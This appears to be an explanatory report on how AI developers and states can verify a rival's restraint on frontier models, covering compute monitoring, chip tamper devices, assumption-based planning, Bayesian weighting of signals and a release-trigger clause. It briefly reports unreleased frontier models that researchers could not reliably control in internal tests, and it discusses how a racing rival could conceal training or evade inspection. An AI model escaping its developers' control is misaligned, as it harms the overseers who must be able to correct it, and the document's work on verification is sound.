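A company that wants rivals to believe it has paused could ask its evaluators a narrow question, such as whether it started any training run above a stated size between two dates. They could answer yes or no without revealing how the company trains its models. OpenAI may already have some of the necessary records. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks and can stop the computing tasks that models run inside the company. If evaluators could read Control Room's logs and check that no computing took place outside it,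 they could confirm a pause within days.

### Why a quiet release schedule is ambiguous

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anyone who followed only public releases would have missed a large advance at both companies.

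Withholding a dangerous model is real restraint and can protect the public from attackers, but it doesn't necessarily slow development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and other work. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. So a company can release nothing and honestly describe itself as cautious while using its best model to build a better one.

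In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers couldn't yet reliably control in internal tests, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, they would stop releasing frontier models even if they kept developing them as fast as ever. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

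Outsiders can't measure this gap because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret. They get occasional glimpses when a company publishes something an internal model has done. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Such achievements show that a company has at least that much capability, but the company chooses when to publish them, so one that publishes nothing may still have results it could publish.

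Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips, is even harder to see because a company can improve its training methods without buying hardware or releasing a model. The perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*, gave outsiders a rare look at this progress, but they can't repeat the measurement on models they don't have.

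Birch's three silent months could therefore mean that it stopped training, that it is using a finished model internally, or that its training run failed. Alder's managers should write down what else they would expect to see in each case. If Birch stopped training for safety's sake, it should be able to say when it stopped, which staff it moved to safety work and who can confirm this. If Birch is racing in secret, it might keep evaluators away from its internal models or publish a result that no public model could produce. A failed run might leave no trace. If Birch won't answer questions about its internal models, Alder shouldn't count the missing release as evidence of restraint, especially since a long enough hidden lead can make secret racing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

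### Signals between states

A government has more ways to watch another state than Alder has to watch Birch. It can already track chip sales, photograph building sites and use spies. These methods are much better at showing how much AI a rival could build than what it has decided to build.

Chips are bought months before the models they will be used to train appear, so purchases give early warning. But a state that had agreed to limit training would still want chips to serve its users, just as the Soviet Union kept preparing for tests during the nuclear test moratorium. Purchase records also omit smuggled chips and those that a country's companies rent abroad.

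Data centres are too large to hide from satellites. Analysts can use a site's cooling equipment and power connections to estimate how much electricity it could draw, as Epoch AI has done for large American sites. If a site can draw one gigawatt and each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run about 500,000 chips. But construction takes a year or more, so a new building was planned before any recent promise of restraint.

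A satellite image also can't show whether those 500,000 chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Electricity use might help a little, since user demand rises and falls through the day while a long training run uses power steadily. But an operator can fill quiet hours with other work. Training has also become harder to distinguish from answering users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces enormous numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of the training involves the same kind of computing.

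Inspectors inside the building could check what the chips were doing. Plans that rely on this kind of verification, such as the US–China coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues, need an agreement that doesn't exist yet. Neither country's account of the September 2026 summit mentions inspections.

The devices that Aarne and Petrie propose attaching to AI chips could do part of the inspectors' job. The casing around each device's processor would disable the processor if anyone tampered with it. Many chips already have security modules, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial designs would often not be secure enough for two hostile governments to rely on, because chipmakers hurry to market and plan for weaker attackers.

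A country would also worry that its rival had built a secret weakness into the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

Factories would then need supervision. Among other checks, inspectors might take apart one finished device in every 1,000. If inspectors pick each device with probability *p* and recognise any altered device they take apart, their chance of catching a cheat who slips *n* altered devices into production is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001, that chance is about 10% for 100 altered devices, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a state that wanted to train a large model in secret, since it would need many chips, but badly against a thief trying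 to copy an existing model out of a protected data centre, who might need only one altered device.

The largest gap would be chips without the devices, including all those that countries already own. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body keep a register of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies searched for anything missing from it. They think countries could expand a basic version fairly quickly but would need longer to reach high confidence. Until then, a state could put its registered chips under inspection while training a model on an undeclared stockpile.

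## Testing the assumption and deciding in advance what to do if it fails

Alder's managers have a forecast that Birch will hold back, a break-even belief and a list of signals to watch. They should still decide, before any evidence arrives, what would change their minds and what they would do then, because once Birch has launched something, Alder's sales team will be asking for a release date and almost any news will look like proof that the race has begun.

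Planners in other fields have methods for testing assumptions and preparing for their failure. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, developed for the Army as the Cold War ended. Planners identify the plan's important assumptions, work out which of them could fail, choose warning signs to watch for, act to make the assumptions more likely to hold, and prepare for their failure. Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check, in which they write down and question the beliefs that guide how they interpret the evidence.

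There is little evidence that either method works. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that American agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improve analysis. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts much more accurate in one of a pair of experiments but had little effect in the other. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. Artner and colleagues also warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking. Alder should therefore keep the exercise short and keep records to find out whether it works.

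The procedure below combines the two methods with the probability calculations from earlier sections. The numbers in the Alder and Birch case are illustrative.

### Find the assumptions the plan can't do without

Alder plans to delay its release from 1 March to 1 June while it builds a fix that stops its model from helping with cyberattacks. *Key Assumptions Check* summarizes a technique in which analysts first write their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and challenge each one.

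Alder concludes that it can wait until June without losing its place in the market or leaving the public exposed. That is true only if Birch also waits, the fix works, customers stay for three months, and no third company has an equally capable model.

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important only if the plan would have to change significantly if it were false. The Army's plans assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption didn't count as important. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work did count, because the plans would have failed without it. In his 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

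By this test, Alder's plan needs Birch to keep its unfixed model off the market until June. The plan still works if Birch's managers don't care about safety and wait only because their lawyers are nervous.

The assumptions that matter most are often unwritten. RAND's team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 of which the Army had stated. When the team later reviewed a sample of the list, it judged that only the unstated ones were arguably important. To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest asking what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to make sense. A decision to favour attack over defence reveals more than a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would plan to train bad ones.

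Alder's engineers, for example, have chosen to retrain the whole model instead of first building a temporary filter. That choice makes sense only if Birch waits the full three months. If Birch releases in April, Alder will have an unfinished fix and nothing it can safely sell.

Next, Alder should ask which assumptions could fail before June, even if its managers don't expect them to. RAND asked a group of experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing the Army's role in it, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. Alder could ask people to imagine returning on 1 June after three months without news. They might ask whether Birch had run short of money, replaced its chief executive or won a large government contract, any of which could make the assumption fail.

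Outsiders are useful for this, because Alder's staff may share a fixed idea of how Birch behaves. Dewar and colleagues also advise against shortening the list too early. For example, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to leave out. If the planners have to drop an assumption from the list, Alder's leaders should explicitly agree.

The list should stay with the plan. According to RAND's 2002 summary of *Assumption-Based Planning*, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

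### Turn each assumption into a forecast that can prove false

Alder's managers need a statement about Birch that both companies could later agree was true or false. "Birch is a responsible company" is too vague because it is compatible with almost anything Birch might do. The managers choose this instead: "Before 1 June, Birch will not give more than 1,000 people outside the company access to its new model unless the model has a working fix against cyberattack misuse."

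The date stops anyone from saying that the forecast will come true eventually. The figure of 1,000 determines in advance whether a small trial counts as a release. Outside testers can check whether a fix works.

The wording of a question can also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a poorly stated question. An analyst who tries to answer it has already accepted that the weapons exist. "When will Birch release?" similarly assumes that Birch will release, so Alder should ask whether Birch will release before June.

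This forecast covers only releases, which is enough for Alder's plan because the plan is meant to keep an unprotected model away from attackers. A plan that depended on Birch slowing its research would need a separate forecast based on different signals.

Alder's managers put the probability that Birch is holding back at 0.6 and write down their reasons. Birch has said it will wait and has copied one of Alder's safety measures before, but it is short of cash. Under the scores used earlier, waiting is the better choice for Alder if the probability is above 0.5, so the managers wait.

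### Work out what each signal is worth

For each signal, the managers estimate how likely they would be to see it if Birch were holding back (*h*) and if Birch were racing (*r*). If *p* is their probability of restraint before the signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability after it:

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

Suppose Birch's chief executive publicly endorses restraint. The managers think a restrained Birch would do this with probability 0.9 and a racing Birch with probability 0.7, since the statement is popular and easy to make. The endorsement therefore raises their probability that Birch is restrained only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or about 0.66.

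Suppose instead that Birch makes a major release without a safety report. The managers put the probability of this at 0.1 if Birch is restrained, since the fix might be in place and the report late, and at 0.5 if Birch is racing. Starting again from 0.6, they calculate the probability that Birch is restrained as 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 0.23, which is well below the break-even belief.

| What Alder sees over the three months | Probability if Birch is holding back | Probability if Birch is racing | Estimate moves from 0.6 to |
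|---|---|---|---|
| Public endorsement of restraint | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| No endorsement | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Major release without a safety report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| No such release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The second row may be surprising. If nearly every restrained company would endorse restraint, a company that says nothing is probably racing, and its silence is much stronger evidence than an endorsement would be. If the managers don't believe this, their 0.9 is too high and they should correct it before using the table.

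If Birch endorses restraint and then releases without a report, the estimate ends at 0.28, so the endorsement barely reduces the effect of the release.

Since the inputs are guesses, the managers should check how far off those guesses would have to be to change the decision. If restrained companies made undocumented releases with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, Alder's estimate that Birch is restrained would be 0.47 after one such release, still just below break-even. With the original likelihoods, Alder would have had to be more than 83% sure beforehand that Birch was restrained to go on waiting after such a release. So the decision to stop waiting doesn't depend on the starting estimate being exactly 0.6. The endorsement matters only to a company whose estimate is close to break-even. It would raise a starting estimate of 0.4 to 0.46, which is too low to justify waiting.

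### When signals repeat each other, or a rival hides

The formula can combine several signals, but only if each adds new information. Suppose Alder hears that Birch has brought forward a product launch, that its safety team is unhappy, and that it has cut short its testing. Each report would have a probability of 0.5 if Birch were holding back and 0.7 if it were racing. One report would lower Alder's estimate that Birch is holding back from 0.6 to 0.52, so Alder would keep waiting. Three independent reports would lower it to 0.35 and set off the alarm.

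But if all three reports come from one angry former employee, they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Intelligence analysts call a similar problem circular reporting, in which one claim is repeated by several sources and so appears to be confirmed. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells analysts to ask whether information is first-, second- or third-hand and whether a separate kind of source supports it. For every new signal, Alder's managers should ask how likely they would have been to see it given what they already knew. If Birch's chief executive endorses restraint on Monday, its press office will repeat the endorsement on Tuesday whether or not the company is racing, so the repetition should not change the managers' estimate.

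Alder could also count the same good news more than once. Counting three newspaper articles based on one speech separately would raise the estimate to 0.76, when the correct figure is still 0.66.

Concealment does more damage because it changes the likelihoods. Suppose Birch learns that Alder watches for releases without safety reports. If Birch is racing, it can publish a thin report or keep its model internal, and the probability that it makes an undocumented release might fall from 0.5 to 0.12. Three months without such a release would then raise Alder's estimate only to 0.61, instead of 0.73. An undocumented release would also become weak evidence of racing. It would lower the estimate only to 0.56, because a careful company would be almost as likely to make one by mistake as a racing company would be to make one by choice.

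If Birch is racing and wants Alder to wait, it also has a reason to praise restraint. If it would praise it with probability 0.95 in that case, its endorsement should lower Alder's estimate slightly, to 0.59.

Alder can't solve this problem by calculation. It can give more weight to signals that a racing company would have to sacrifice something to fake, and it can ask for each signal what Birch would do if Birch knew Alder was watching. The Defense Intelligence Agency says analysts too often leave deception to a separate review, and that they learn more if they consider it while checking the source and the information.

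### Set the trigger before the evidence arrives

Alder's trigger is an estimate below 0.5, but a number alone is easy to manipulate. After Birch's launch, a manager who wants to release could argue that the launch was ten times as likely from a racing company, while one who wants to wait could say it was only twice as likely. Alder should fix the likelihoods in advance and use them to list the events that set off the trigger. The list would include a major release without a safety report but not an unfavourable newspaper article.

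Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they find ambiguity the harder problem. In one of RAND's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and planners looked for an event that would show this happening. A single UN intervention wouldn't be enough, nor would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. For signals like these, someone has to judge how many instances are enough, and Alder should name that person now. It should also decide who watches each signal. Its security engineers are best placed to test Birch's models, and its lawyers to read Birch's legal filings.

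### Make restraint likelier and prepare for its failure

RAND's method separates shaping actions from hedges. Dewar gives the example of a driver who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. If the driver also asks a neighbour for permission to borrow a car in case theirs breaks down anyway, that is a hedge.

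Alder's shaping actions should make waiting easier for Birch. Alder could publish its method for fixing the weakness, which would shorten Birch's delay as well as its own. It could also let an outside evaluator confirm that it is waiting, so that Birch has less reason to fear waiting alone. Alder's hedges include the customer contracts and help for likely targets that it had already considered, and the temporary filter that its engineers had left out.

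Planners usually find hedges harder to think of, because they have to imagine that the plan has already failed. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did this when considering a costly gas platform in the North Atlantic. Its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union selling cheap gas to Europe, and Shell worked to lower the platform's cost. It also refused to pay high prices for other companies' oil fields. According to Dewar and colleagues, when oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

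Alder can't do everything at once. Dewar and colleagues would have Alder ask, for each action, how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action takes. If the action takes longer than the warning lasts, Alder must start now. Birch could release without any notice, and the temporary filter takes five weeks to build, so Alder has to start building it in March. A public statement takes a day, so Alder can wait until it needs one.

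Hedges also lower the trigger, because Alder's break-even belief falls from 50% to 40% after accounting for the hedges' cost. An undocumented release would still set off the trigger, but a weaker signal that left the estimate at 45% no longer would.

### Choose a response to a failed assumption

Suppose Birch has released its model and outside testers confirm that it has no fix. Alder can respond in several ways, some of which it can combine.

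Alder could keep waiting alone. In the earlier example, this keeps a second unprotected model off the market, which lowers the risk of a serious attack by one percentage point and costs Alder $250 million. Waiting is then worthwhile if Alder's managers value the damage from an attack at more than $25 billion. Alder would also lose some influence if customers and staff left for Birch.

Alder could instead match Birch's speed but keep a minimum of safeguards, releasing with the temporary filter and adding the full fix later. This would save most of its sales, but some attacks could get past the filter, and its engineers would have to finish the fix while supporting a product in use. Managers should write down the minimum beforehand, because if they choose it in the week after a rival's launch, they will be tempted to choose whatever is ready.

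As a compromise, Alder could wait a fixed term, such as another 30 days, and then decide again. This would cost about $83 million if its losses build up evenly. In that time, Alder would learn how many customers were leaving and whether attackers were using Birch's model. A fixed term makes sense when a fix is nearly finished, but Alder's managers might renew it out of habit or let it run out without discussing it.

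Publicly challenging Birch or asking it to accept an inspection costs little money, but a false accusation would damage the trust both companies need, and Birch would probably demand the same access to Alder. Inspections are also slow. METR needed more than two months for each of its reviews of Anthropic's August report, although Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving a report. Alder should therefore ask for an answer to one narrow question, such as whether the fix is active. Its lawyers should see the request first, because an offer to wait if Birch waits could break antitrust law.

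The last option is to ask the government to intervene, since it can compel Birch to answer and can impose rules on every company at once. Alder would lose control of what happened next. Officials might take months, write rules that hurt Alder more than Birch, or decide they want the race to continue. They would also be suspicious of Alder's motives, because it would be complaining about a competitor's product. If attackers can already use Birch's model, Alder should warn the security agencies whatever else it does, because they can help the likely victims. A government whose rival is another state has no higher authority to ask, and would have to turn to allies or to an inspectorate that both sides accept.

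Alder's managers decide that if Birch's model has no fix, they will warn the agencies and release their own model with the temporary filter. They will wait alone only if the filter fails its tests.

### Stop a false alarm from starting a race

On 10 April, Birch makes a major release with no safety report. Suppose its fix works and the report is merely late. If Alder responds by releasing its own unfixed model, Birch's managers will see that Alder has broken its word and will have less reason to hold back their next model. The two companies will then be racing because a report was late, even though both wanted to wait.

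Such accidents needn't be rare. According to the table, a restrained company has a 10% chance of making an undocumented release in any three-month period. If two restrained companies watch each other, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% in three months and 57% in a year, assuming the releases are independent. So if each company starts racing as soon as an alarm goes off, they will probably be racing within a year.

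A second check helps a great deal. Alder asks an outside tester to check whether Birch's released model has a working fix. Suppose the tester notices a missing fix 80% of the time and wrongly reports one missing 10% of the time. If the tester finds a working fix, Alder's estimate rises from 0.23 to 0.57, which is enough to go on waiting. If the tester finds none, it falls to 0.04. With the tester's check, the chance of an uncorrected false alarm in a year is 8%, compared with 57% without it.

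The check takes ten days, which in this example means losing about $27 million in sales if Birch really is racing. It also misses some real races, so a racing Birch would set off a confirmed alarm in 40% of three-month periods instead of 50%. The tester must examine the model itself, because a tester who relied on the absence of a report would only repeat the first signal.

Whether the check is worth the ten days depends on how Birch would respond to a release by Alder. On the earlier scores, ignoring any loss from the ten days, the check raises Alder's expected result from 0.31 to 0.41 if Birch would respond by racing, but only from 0.42 to 0.43 if Birch would keep waiting. Alder should therefore be most careful about false alarms when its rival is watching it closely.

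Alder can also match the strength of its response to the evidence. In their model of an AI agreement, Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected breach leads straight to an unrestricted race. They acknowledge that this is too simple, because suspicious behaviour ranges from refusing one inspection to using an unverified model. They suggest that whether an agreement lasts may depend largely on how well states handle the cases in between.

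Alder's managers agree on three steps:

- After a missing report or a credible rumour, they put the remaining hedges in place, ask Birch for an explanation and order the outside test. They keep waiting.
- If the test finds no fix, they release with the minimum safeguards. If Birch blocks the test and won't answer within ten working days, they ask the government to investigate.
- If there is strong evidence that Birch is also racing to build its next model, they reopen the whole plan, including the parts that concern research.

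A rival could exploit such a ladder by committing many small breaches, each too minor to trigger the next step. Alder therefore adds a rule that three unexplained alarms in a year count as a blocked test. Alder also needs to give Birch a way to recover from a breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught breaking an agreement could temporarily accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections. Birch could, for example, let outside testers examine its next two models before release. Aarne and Petrie add that trust would still be hard to rebuild, because finding one secret data centre raises the question of how many others there are.

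Alder can publish in advance a list of the events that would worry it and how it plans to respond. If Birch knows that a late report will cause alarm, it can publish on time or explain the delay. But if Birch is racing, it also learns what to hide, so Alder can keep some of its ways of gathering information private.

### Record what happened

In this case the outside tester finds that Birch's fix works. Birch publishes its report eight days later and keeps its promise until June. Alder records the forecast, its original probability of 0.6, the likelihoods it had set, the false alarm, the tester's correct result, and the forecast's success.

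One result is almost no evidence of whether 0.6 was a good estimate. If Alder makes 20 such forecasts and the estimate is good, about 12 should come true. If only five do, Alder trusts its rivals too much, and if 19 do, it trusts them too little. Alder should also track how many of its alarms prove false. If four of the first five do, restrained companies make undocumented releases more often than the managers assumed, and the managers should raise the 0.1 in the table.

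The record should include what Alder did, because Birch may have waited partly due to Alder's efforts to influence it. When a forecast fails, the record should also give the reason. Birch may never have meant to wait, or it may have meant to and then run out of money. Those explanations would call for different signals next time.

### Redraft a vague clause

Suppose that Alder's published plan had only this to say about rivals: "We may adjust our safeguards if competitors do." Under that sentence, Alder could release an unfixed model on the strength of a rumour, on the word of the manager who stood to gain most, and for ever. A better clause for Alder's delay might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

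1. *Evidence.* Alder may release this model before the full fix is ready only if a named competitor has given more than 1,000 outside users a model with similar cyberattack abilities and no working fix. An outside tester must confirm this by testing the released model, and a second source that does not rely on the tester must support it. A missing safety report, a rumour or an executive's remark starts a check but does not meet this condition.
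2. *Judge.* A panel of three people appointed by Alder's board decides by majority whether the evidence is sufficient. No member may work for Alder or have a financial interest in Alder or the competitor. Alder's managers may submit evidence but may not vote.
3. *Deadline.* The panel meets within two working days of an alarm and decides within ten. If it cannot confirm the evidence by then, Alder keeps waiting and the panel looks again after 30 days. Alder publishes the decision and the reasons before any release.
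4. *Minimum safeguards.* Whatever competitors do, Alder will not release the model unless outside testers find that the temporary filter blocks at least 95% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Alder will also check who its users are, protect the model's weights as fully as before, and stay able to withdraw the model within 24 hours.
5. *Way back.* Permission to use the temporary filter lapses after 60 days unless the panel renews it on new evidence. If the competitor installs a working fix or withdraws its model, permission lapses after 14 days. When it lapses, Alder must install the full fix or withdraw the model.

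This clause sets an absolute minimum, whereas the adjustment clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the minimum relative to the rival's safeguards and doesn't provide for a return to the ordinary safeguards. For the panel, Alder could borrow from Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisations should not depend entirely on AI companies for income.

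Before adopting the clause, Alder should test it on invented events. In the case of Birch's late report, an alarm would start a check, the tester would find the fix, and Alder would keep waiting. If Birch had released without a fix, Alder could have followed with its filter within about two and a half weeks. The second check causes that delay, and Alder should tell its sales team about it before they have to explain it to customers.

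The clause covers only public models. A plan that depends on slower development would need a different first paragraph, based on reports from evaluators inside the rival company. It would also have to state what Alder will do if the rival refuses them access.
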